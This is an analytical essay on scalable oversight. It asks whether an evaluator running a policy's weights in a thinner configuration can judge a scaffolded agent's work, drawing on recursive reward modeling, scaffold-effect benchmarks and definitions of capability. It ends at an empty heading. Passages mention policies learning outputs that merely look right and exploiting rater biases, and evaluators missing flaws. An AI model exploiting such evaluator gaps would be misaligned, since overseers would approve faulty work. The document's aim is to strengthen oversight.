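# Whether an evaluator with the same weights has the same capability as a scaffolded policy

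## What is claimed when an evaluator copy is said to match the policy?

Scalable oversight, sometimes called amplified oversight, is the part of AI safety research on how people can judge an AI system's work when it is too long or too difficult for them to check unaided. Most proposals give the human judge an AI assistant, and in several of them the assistant is, or may be, a copy of the system whose work is being judged. The reason for using a copy is that it should be as capable as the original, and how closely it matches depends on what the developer copied. A current AI agent consists of a trained neural network together with ordinary software and working material, so copying only the network leaves out the rest.

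Suppose a company gives a coding agent the specification for a clinic chain's booking system and leaves it running for four hours. The agent splits the specification into features and writes them one at a time. It runs tests, reads the error messages, changes how it stores time zones, and records the reason in a notes file. It finishes with a working application and a two-page summary. An employee then opens a new session with the same model, pastes in the summary and the main source files, and asks whether the work is sound. Forty seconds later, the model replies that it is, apart from a small problem with input validation.

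The same weights produced both the application and the verdict. Weights are the learned numbers of a neural network, and they stay fixed after training, so a developer can load identical weights into as many sessions as the hardware allows. The two sessions differed in nearly everything else. The agent had a scaffold (many sources say "harness"), which is the program around a model that calls it repeatedly, keeps state between calls and connects it to tools such as a file system or a test runner. Its four hours of work also took far more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it runs, than the fresh session's forty-second reply. The agent had also built up run state, which is the notes, reasoning, files and test results that a system accumulates during a task. The fresh session received only a small part of this run state, and some of what it received was the agent's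 own account of how the work had gone.

Here, the policy is the whole system whose behaviour people want to train or judge, including its scaffold. The evaluator is whatever does the judging, with or without a human. In the clinic case, the evaluator consists of the fresh session and the employee who reads its reply. Because the session runs on the policy's weights, it is an evaluator copy. A configuration is a particular choice of inference compute, tools, memory and scaffold for given weights. The company therefore ran the same weights in two configurations, one with ample resources for the work and one with very few for the check.

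Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a scaffold with a planner, a generator and an evaluator for unsupervised coding sessions lasting several hours, and used structured files to pass context from one session to the next. InfoQ (2026) reported runs of five to fifteen iterations with this scaffold, some of them up to four hours long. The files are needed because a model starts each new session with no memory of the last. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, describes a common loop in which one file holds the plan, another the progress log and a third the standing rules, and every iteration begins by reading them from disk. An iteration that could not open those files would have no record of the project's progress, and an evaluator copy that isn't given them is in much the same position.

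### Recursive reward modeling

Developers want AI judges because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the policy's weights so that its outputs score well with it. Much of the method's appeal is that rating an answer usually takes people less effort than writing a good one. But the training signal can only be as good as the ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plan, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to tell whether it achieves what the client wanted. Raters who cannot check this will reward what looks right, and training then pushes the policy towards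 producing outputs that look right.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a way around this, which they call recursive reward modeling. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists it among the proposed mechanisms for amplified oversight.

The procedure first trains agent 1, using human feedback, on a task that people can judge unaided. Agent 1 then helps the user judge the outcomes of a harder task, on which agent 2 is being trained. At step k, agent k−1 assists the user, the user's feedback trains a reward model, and the reward model trains agent k. The assistance can include background information, summaries of large amounts of data, solutions to sub-problems that the user has separated out, or even an interpretation of what goes on inside agent k. The user still makes the judgement at every step but does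 a shrinking share of the total work.

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper about them. The developers train another agent to review the paper, judging whether the experiments were done correctly, the writing is clear, the result is novel and interesting, and the text reports the data accurately. Leike and colleagues compare this with peer review, where scientists routinely assess work that took far more effort to produce than to review. Much of what the agent has to judge lies outside the paper's text. A reviewer cannot confirm from the manuscript alone that the experiments went as described, and needs the logs, the code, or the means to run something again. Leike and colleagues leave open what the reviewing agent gets to see.

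For the recursion to scale, Leike and colleagues require the reviewing agent's task to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent under review. They assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They do not assume that the two agents are equally strong. The reviewer, agent k−1, may well be weaker, and normally is when agents are trained one at a time.

Leike and colleagues first describe the agents as trained in sequence, then remark that joint training might make more sense in practice, since each agent would train on the right distribution of cases. They add that the agents "may share model parameters or even be copies of the same agent", playing an adversarial game against each other. They present this as an option for the training set-up and draw no conclusion from it about how capable the judge will be.

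The words "or even" in that remark join two different arrangements. Agents that share parameters have the same weights, but a copy of an agent has to share more than that, at least under the definition Leike and colleagues give earlier in the paper. They define an agent's policy as a mapping from the history so far (every action taken and observation received) to a probability distribution over the next action. That mapping includes whatever a scaffold contributes between history and action, so two systems with the same weights and different scaffolds generally run different policies. The clinic's evaluator shares the agent's parameters without being a copy of the agent. Even a perfect copy of the mapping would start from a different input, because only the first session's history contains the four hours of actions and observations.

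Leike and colleagues use an analogy with logic that shows how much the assistant's strength matters. Ordinary reward modeling resembles solving a formula of the form ∃x φ(x), where the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user checks whether it satisfies φ. One level up, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Agent 2 proposes x, agent 1 responds with assistance y, and the user evaluates x with the help of y. Further levels add further alternating quantifiers. In the research example, x can be read as the paper and y as an objection to it, so that a good paper is one that survives every objection. The quantifier ranges over all possible objections, but a real reviewing agent raises only those it can find with the time and access it has. If a fatal objection exists and agent 1 misses it, the user approves a bad paper and the training rewards agent 2 for writing it.

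Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether such errors accumulate, with small mistakes by agent k−1 leading to larger ones in agent k. They suggest that if the accumulation can be bounded, one can argue that the whole hierarchy is aligned, using reasoning similar to mathematical induction.

Leike approached the same difficulty as a question of trust in the later talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. His example is a language model that writes an entire codebase. People struggle to find every bug in a codebase, but they can usually confirm a bug once somebody points to the line and names an input that triggers it. So a second language model, trained only on tasks that people can evaluate directly, looks for bugs to help people judge the codebase. This works to the extent that the assistant finds the bugs. At the next level, the assistant itself does work that people cannot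 check directly, and Leike called knowing when to trust it there a core open part of the scheme.

### The parity argument

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied a model that writes critiques of an answer for a human rater to read. They worried that a model trained on careless ratings might learn to produce answers that look good but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases, and they hoped that an "equally smart" critique model could help people notice the flaws. Because they trained one model jointly to answer and to critique, they inferred that there was no capability asymmetry between the two roles. The critique model should therefore "know" about any mistake that the answering model "knows about" (the quotation marks are theirs).

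Generalised from that setting to any policy whatever, the thought becomes what one may call the parity argument:

1. The evaluator copy has the same weights as the policy.
2. The weights fix the capability of any system that runs on them.
3. So the evaluator copy is as capable as the policy.
4. An evaluator as capable as the policy can judge the policy's work.
5. So evaluation keeps pace with the policy, however capable the policy becomes.

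The numbered form is a reconstruction, and the literature backs its parts very unevenly.

Step 1, sameness of weights, is a design decision that developers now make routinely. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a training loop for models that grade answers against a list of criteria. The current model writes a grading, a snapshot of the same model audits the reasoning behind it, and the audit score becomes the reward. The snapshot takes on the new weights after each update, so the two never differ by more than the update in progress. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a single policy trained to split up a task, hand the parts to child agents that run the same policy, and score the results against criteria it wrote itself. The environment scores only the task as a whole.

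Two sources state step 3, equal capability, fairly directly. Saunders and colleagues infer it, and *RecurSE* says that refreshing the auditor's weights transfers the updated judging capability into the auditing role without separate training. Both claims are reasonable in their own settings. In the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the question, answer and critique were all texts of limited length, and neither role had tools or a scaffold. In *RecurSE*, the two roles are similar, since grading an answer and auditing a grading both involve applying criteria to a text. When the configurations are that similar, little besides the weights could make one side stronger.

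Neither work asserts step 2, the general claim that weights fix capability. Their inferences need it only in cases where it is an almost trivial assumption. Leike and colleagues do not assert it either, and one of their passages suggests otherwise. They say an agent's performance can be raised or lowered by changing the planning horizon or the number of rollouts in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations before choosing a move. Rollouts are computation and are not stored in the weights. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes a related point about language models, that harnesses encode assumptions about what Claude cannot do on its own. It adds that these assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

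Summaries are probably responsible for some of the shift from "may share parameters" to "is the same system". *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, explains recursive reward modeling as reward learning "on an amplified version of itself". The survey numbers the successive agents separately, so a careful reader can still tell them apart. But "itself" makes it easy to picture the policy and evaluator as one system and to forget that agent k−1 was supposed to have a narrower task.

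Researchers have mostly hoped for, rather than asserted, step 4, that an equally capable evaluator can judge the work. Saunders and colleagues hoped that the critique model would *help* people notice flaws, which is a weaker claim than that it can judge. Shah and colleagues describe debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. They hope the exchange will bring out some of the knowledge behind an answer. They also say that, for debate to succeed, refuting a lie has to be easier than getting away with one. Equal capability does not guarantee this condition, and they describe whether it holds as "a major focus of current work".

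On step 5, Saunders and colleagues write that critique ability "keeps up" as models grow, but they report this as a trend in their summarization experiments and do not deduce it from shared weights. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the broader evidence on AI-assisted judging as "promising but mixed".

If the argument fails, it fails at step 2 or step 4. The developer makes step 1 true by loading the weights, and the two conclusions follow from their premises as long as "capable" means the same thing throughout. Both doubtful premises are easy to misjudge from the clinic example alone. If the company buys better weights, the evaluator copy improves the same day, and to that extent evaluation keeps pace. If the company instead gives the agent a better test runner and eight hours rather than four, the two sides still have the same weights, as step 1 requires, but the employee's single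 prompt is no better than it was the day before.

Failure at step 2 would not prove the evaluator inadequate, though. For example, the agent may have mishandled the night the clocks go back, so that two patients can book the same slot. A session with a fraction of the agent's resources could expose that mistake with one well-chosen test case, if it can run the test, while a session with all the agent's resources might repeat the agent's reasoning about time zones and approve the mistake.

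## How much can a scaffold change what the same weights do?

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of machine reasoning, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same tasks with two different scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the other. If weights fixed the capability of every system that runs on them, as step 2 of the parity argument claims, the two scores should have been about equal.

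### The games and the score

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move, or clicks on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what it learned on earlier ones. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and considered only games that at least two finished on first contact.

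The score is not a pass rate. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency. Let *a* be the number of actions an agent takes to finish a level, and *h* the number for a typical person (roughly the median among people who finished it). The level then scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average over its levels, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. A cap stops fast play on some levels from making up for levels the agent never finished. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

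On a five-level game, an agent that finishes every level in twice the human number of actions scores 25%. An agent that matches people on four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or about 67%. Astra's 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it won. The score also doesn't reflect how much computing a run used, because it counts moves in the game but not reasoning. The foundation reports cost separately.

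### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the Semi-Private set of 55 unpublished games under two scaffolds, which differ in what the model keeps from earlier turns. The Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's own interface to preserve the model's hidden reasoning (the working it produces before its visible reply) from one request to the next, and to compact the history when a conversation gets long. ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning, and neither could an outside judge.

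ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six settings of reasoning effort, the option that controls how much the model thinks before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
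| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The scaffold mattered more than the reasoning setting. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from none to maximum in the Standard scaffold added 27.5 points, while switching to the Provider Adapter with effort still at none added 61.5. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard scaffold by 34 points.

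The better runs also cost less at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both scaffolds solved, across the public and Semi-Private games, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter a model's input and output) and were about 3.66 times faster. So the gain did not come from using more inference compute. A model uses extra tokens when it has to work out the game again on every turn.

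ARC Prize's testing policy is to publish a single run rather than an average, so the lower Standard score at "low" than at "none" may be only noise. The Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that they could not show a benefit from reasoning effort. But the gaps of 36 to 80 points between the columns at all six settings are far too large and too consistent to be caused by noise in single runs. Tools should not explain the gaps either, since the same policy withholds code execution and other extra tools unless ARC Prize declares them.

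Astra did take notes under the Standard scaffold. It tracked objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game, and ARC Prize found these notes more precise than other models' notes. The notes helped it a great deal. Astra scored 62.7% under this scaffold and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, which TNW rightly treats as the fair comparison between the two models. The new weights added about 55 points, and a new scaffold added about 36 more. The weights therefore matter a great deal, but the gain from the scaffold shows that they don't determine by themselves what a system can do, as Step 2 requires.

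### OpenAI's account of the gap

OpenAI had looked into the same problem two months earlier because Sol's low score puzzled its staff. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official scaffold, and 38.3% with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The second run used a sixth as many output tokens as the first.

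OpenAI gives two causes. First, the official scaffold discarded all of Sol's private reasoning after each action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Second, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early moves and observations. Those observations may have revealed the game's rules, which the player must discover.

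Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives a separate score for each setting. The bottom row of ARC Prize's table suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. If an effort of "none" really leaves no hidden reasoning, there was none to retain, yet the gap was still 61.5 points. How the scaffold handles long histories may therefore matter more than the order of OpenAI's explanation implies, but nobody has published a run that would settle this.

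OpenAI has an interest in this account because a low score on a well-known test is bad publicity, and the remedy it recommends to developers and people who compare models is its own API with its own settings. It also ran the experiment itself, on public games. ARC Prize's runs on Astra are better evidence because the foundation used unpublished games, and they support the same conclusion. Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 62.7% aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of games. ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which set is harder, calling the public games easier in its April 2026 paper but harder in its current testing policy.

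OpenAI also has a technical point in its favour. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible and runs them that way in its products, so a scaffold that removes the reasoning puts the model in a situation it had little training for. ARC Prize kept the Standard scaffold anyway and now reports both results. It wants one provider-neutral interface for comparing all models, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

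An older reason concerns scaffolds that bring in knowledge from outside the model. The foundation hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation also released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, with no contribution from the model. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, supply no hints about the games and only return to the model its own earlier observations and reasoning.

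*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares two scaffolds for OpenAI's Codex coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, one general and one organised specially for these games. The special scaffold prescribed how to arrange the work by level and attempt, and when to restart a lost game, but it supplied no rules or solutions. It still did better, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov then had a short script make the restart decision instead of the model. The script followed a convention that the general agent had already read in its instructions but did not apply reliably, and this change alone recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap.

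### Comparisons in which the scaffold made little difference

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, and work on coding agents often finds much smaller effects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR normally uses two generic scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds sub-agents that propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understate what the models can do, given how much work companies put into commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

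METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with generic scaffolds, using one model for each. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the results that show how easily chance could reverse a ranking), so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, so if anything the generic scaffold did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

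METR gives some reasons for caution. GPT-5 is not the version that OpenAI tuned for Codex, and METR's adaptations of the two products were a little rough. Both products also mostly serve people who check in on the work, so GPT-5 in Codex would end a fully automated run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Both models are also well behind the frontier by now. Still, the finding fits METR's earlier, less formal tests on other models.

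Very small scaffolds do well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Mini-SWE-agent is about a hundred lines of Python whose only tool is a command line. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives 76.8% for mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% for OpenHands, a much larger system, with Claude models of the Opus 4 and 4.5 generation. With the older GPT-4o, the survey's range is wider, from 23.2% to 38.8%. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues put mini-SWE-agent's results in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, but warn that developers reported the figures themselves, for different models and dates.

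*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) is a more controlled comparison. It ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with nearly identical instructions. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero at that sample size. Token use differed much more, with the OpenCode scaffold using about forty times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of this gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, but that hardly explains all of it.

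The three scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern held for both models. When stuck, Goose tended to stop without committing to a wrong solution. OpenHands more often accepted a plausible wrong answer or ran out of turns, and OpenCode ran out of time. Scaffolds with equal pass rates can therefore behave very differently. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found the same on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 read its answer from an image of a figure in 3% of runs with Claude Code and in 62% with another scaffold.

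### Which components carry the gain

The best-known attempt to test a scaffold's components separately is *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Lin and colleagues started with GPT-5.4 in a minimal scaffold that had one command-line tool. Over ten rounds, another agent running the same model read the records of failed runs and rewrote the scaffold. The success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line benchmark, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added each evolved component to the starting scaffold on its own.

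| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | The 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Long-term memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All components | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory holds twelve lessons from earlier runs, such as leaving a margin on performance limits. The main tool is a command line that also shows hints from files near each command. Middleware is code that runs between the model's calls, and here it forces a final check before the agent may finish. Adding 79 lines of general working discipline to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every session, did slightly worse than making no change.

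Barbaste and colleagues cite this result as evidence that tools, middleware and memory help and that a system prompt alone doesn't. The ranking is plausible, but the numbers are uncertain. Each of the 89 tasks counts for 1.1 points, so the harm from the system prompt amounts to about two tasks. Lin and colleagues also tuned the scaffold on the same tasks that produced the scores. When they moved it unchanged to SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.6% (Barbaste and colleagues give 71.9%) against the starting scaffold's 75.2%, though with 12% fewer tokens. It did improve other companies' models on Terminal-Bench 2, by 5.1 to 10.1 points.

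The components also interfere with one another. The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained 7.3, and on the hard tasks memory alone beat the full scaffold by ten points. Lin and colleagues think that several components push the agent to re-check its work, which wastes turns on long tasks. The best configuration for given weights is therefore hard to find, and simply adding more features is a poor way to find it.

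Changing a prompt can also affect performance. Rodionov changed one instruction in his general scaffold to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded the agent of the goal and resumed the session. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and effort that he tried, while Terminal-Bench scores changed slightly in both directions. The instruction changed when control passed from the model to the script, and the runs also cost more, so he cannot tell whether the gains came from better use of information or from additional inference.

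### Where large differences appear

Studies that vary the scaffold across several kinds of task find that its effect depends heavily on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, with low values meaning that the ranking changes a lot when the scaffold does. It estimates 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, with a wide margin of error on the second. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Those scaffolds came from different teams and differ in many ways, so the figures show how large the effect is but not what causes it.

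*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling questions for general assistants. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but he rejected that prediction after seeing the results. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model he tested, they differed by 14 points on the harder questions, and by 28 once he excluded runs that a software defect had spoiled. The 28-point gap calls for caution because the weakest scaffold in that comparison was the simple baseline, which also had a different set of tools.

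Small studies of scaffold effects deserve some suspicion. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of fifteen on a customer-service benchmark, and estimates the noise from running each task only once at about two tasks.

A scaffold seems to matter most when it deprives the model of something the task requires. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to accumulate knowledge over many moves, and the official scaffold discarded much of it. METR compared scaffolds that all gave the model a working loop and usable tools, and the elaborate products did not measurably outperform the plain ones. A model's strength alone is a poor guide to how much the scaffold matters. Astra is far stronger than GPT-4o, yet its scores still moved by more than 35 points with the scaffold. No study has tested this explanation directly,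 and the gaps on GAIA and HAL may have other causes.

That pattern is unfavourable for the clinic's evaluator copy, which lacked the test runner and most of the history of the work. But the evidence applies to it only by analogy. The experiments varied the scaffold of a model doing a task, with success decided by something else, such as a game or a test suite. They did not vary the scaffold of a model judging another system's work. A poor scaffold might harm judging less, because checking a finished route through a maze takes less memory than finding one. It might also harm judging more, because a judge that cannot run anything must rely on the policy's account.

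Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring how well an evaluator with the same weights can judge a scaffolded policy. One agent rewrote the scaffold for another agent with the same weights. It read detailed records of that agent's runs and predicted before each new round which tasks its edits would fix and which they would break. It was right about 33.7% of the tasks it expected to fix, about five times the rate of random guessing. It was right about 11.8% of the tasks it expected to break, only about twice the rate of guessing. The agent could explain why its edits should help, but even with the same weights and detailed records it foresaw only 11.1% of the breakages that occurred.

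## In what sense do two copies have the same capability?

We can describe Astra's very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 by saying that Astra was able to play the games all along and the Standard scaffold got in its way, or by saying that Astra isn't able to play them well in the Standard scaffold. Both descriptions fit the facts, because "able" leaves open whether the speaker is holding the circumstances fixed. The parity argument uses "capable" in its second and fourth steps, but the second is plausible only on one of these readings and the fourth only on the other.

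### Capability as a property of the model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin treat capability as something a model keeps when its circumstances change. They identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every possible next token. The prompt, the method of choosing a token from the scores and the scaffold are background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this way of defining the model largely conventional, and defend it by arguing that evaluators vary these conditions while testing what they regard as one model.

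Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost the skill. Similarly, a model's failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that it lacks an ability. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners already hold something like the view that a model is able to do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions.

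They think that view is too broad because it counts coincidences as capabilities. A model told to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right without adding. So they require that the model reliably succeed at X when it "tries" to do X, meaning only that aiming at X best explains its output. One can test this by changing the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus".

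Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also attribute capability to the model, but they define it by average performance, whereas Harding and Sharadin look at performance under the best conditions. On their definition, a model has a capability if its mean score over distributions of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. A model that needs one unusual prompt could fail this test, so they distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

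Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A vector derived from a 14-billion-parameter model raised the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 from 8.0% to 20.1% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, compared with 18.2% for a version with further training and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The vector may have transferred some of the larger model's ability, but a vector from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also raised the 14-billion-parameter one from 61.1% to 71.3% on a different mathematics test, and a smaller model is less likely to supply an ability that a larger one lacks.

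Any ability latent in the policy's weights is also latent in the weights of an evaluator copy. But an employee who asks the copy for a verdict benefits only from the abilities that the session's prompt and tools bring out.

### Capability relative to a budget

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, defines capability relative to limits on resources. A system starts in some state, receives a task and some additional input, does a certain amount of computation (its "work") and returns an output. Each task has a required level of performance, a limit on the length of the additional input and a limit on work. The system's capability is the set of tasks on which it can reach the required level within both limits. The same system may therefore have a capability when the work limit is high and lack it when the limit is low.

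Information can reduce the computation a task requires. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program searches for the single string of binary digits that a checker accepts by trying the candidates in order. For a string of 20 digits, this can take 2²⁰ tests, about a million. Each correct digit supplied at the start halves that number, so ten digits leave 1,024 tests and all twenty leave one. An agent's notes file can reduce an evaluator's work in the same way.

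For systems whose output varies from run to run, such as language models, Sunehag adds a required probability of success. If one model solves a problem on a single attempt with probability 1/10 and another with probability 2/5, the weaker model needs 22 independent attempts to reach a 90% chance of success and the stronger one needs 5. The same arithmetic applies to two copies of the stronger model in different roles. A policy copy that makes five attempts succeeds about 92% of the time, provided its scaffold can recognise a correct attempt, while an evaluator copy with one attempt succeeds 40% of the time.

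Sunehag also observes that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean the trained weights and sometimes the whole workflow around them. Either usage is fine as long as the speaker sticks to it throughout a comparison.

### Attainable and configured capability

Let θ stand for the weights, c for the inference compute, u for the tools, m for the memory (including any run state the system can read) and s for the scaffold. For a task t with a stated test of success, let

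p(t; θ, c, u, m, s)

be the probability that the system consisting of these parts succeeds. Then fix a threshold δ, such as 0.8, at which a success rate counts as reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind, under a fixed compute budget, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses.

Write k for a whole configuration (c, u, m, s), K for the set of configurations that somebody permits, and T for the set of tasks of interest. There are then two natural things to call the capability of the weights θ:

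- Configured capability: Conf(θ, k) = { t in T : p(t; θ, k) ≥ δ }
- Attainable capability: Att(θ, K) = { t in T : p(t; θ, k) ≥ δ for at least one k in K }

The task set T should include judging tasks, such as deciding whether a booking system can double-book a patient, as well as production tasks, such as writing the system. Attainable capability assumes the best configuration for each task, so there may be no single configuration that achieves all of it.

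Harding and Sharadin make nearly the same distinction, between a generic ability and a "deployment-specific" one. If a company runs a model behind a content filter that blocks every harmful output, the model still has the generic ability to produce such output, but the model and filter together lack the deployment-specific ability.

Written out like this, step 2 of the parity argument is the claim that p depends only on θ. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a formal treatment of systems that combine models, tools and services, shows why this is the wrong form for a theory of capability. Two components can jointly produce a capability that neither produces alone, and a diagram in which each capability follows from a single component cannot represent that. Finding the clinic system's clock-change fault may be such a case, if it requires both weights good enough to suggest the right test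 and a tool that can run it.

### An invented example

These are invented success probabilities for the clinic agent and the fresh session that checked its work. Both ran on the same weights, and δ = 0.8.

| Task | Agent's configuration: four hours, test runner, notes | Session's configuration: forty seconds, pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| Write a booking system with no double-booking fault | 0.90 | 0.02 |
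| Detect a double-booking fault in a finished system | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Notice a missing input check | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The agent's configured capability includes all three tasks, and the session's includes only the last. The attainable capability of both includes all three, as long as the company is willing to use either configuration for either job.

Suppose the agent writes 200 booking systems, of which 20 have the fault. A manager who thinks the session is as capable as the agent will expect it to catch 17. It catches 6, and the other 14 go to clinics.

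If the company then gives the agent eight hours, and K already included eight-hour runs, attainable capability is unchanged and still equal on both sides. The session still detects only 30% of the faults presented to it.

### Where the meaning changes

On the attainable reading, step 2 is trivially true if the evaluator and the policy have the same permitted configurations. Both then have the same θ and K, so Att(θ, K) is the same set for each. This condition fails if the policy keeps its working memory in a form that nobody can load into another session. The evaluator's K is then smaller than the policy's, and even their attainable capabilities may differ.

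Step 4 concerns an actual verdict. Whether the employee hears about the fault depends on what the session did with forty seconds and some pasted text, so it depends on Conf(θ, k) for that particular k. An evaluator without a test runner that misses the fault has still approved a faulty system, even if it would have found the fault with one. So step 4 can be true only if "as capable" refers to configured capability, and on that reading step 2 is false, as Astra's two scores show. The argument looks valid because both steps use the same word, but the word changes meaning between them, which is equivocation.

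Counting the scaffolding as part of the model doesn't help. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a scaffolding feature that stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model, and that an especially complex scaffold seems to create a new model. On this convention, the agent and the fresh session are different models that share weights. This removes the ambiguity but leaves no reason to think that they are equally capable.

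A defender might weaken step 4 to say that, since the copy has the same attainable capability, somebody could configure it to judge as well as the policy would. This is a much better claim. The conclusion then becomes that evaluation can keep pace if somebody finds and pays for a suitable evaluator configuration every time the policy gets more compute or better tools. That depends on the developer's effort and budget, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that finding the configuration may be hard.

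### The case for speaking of weights

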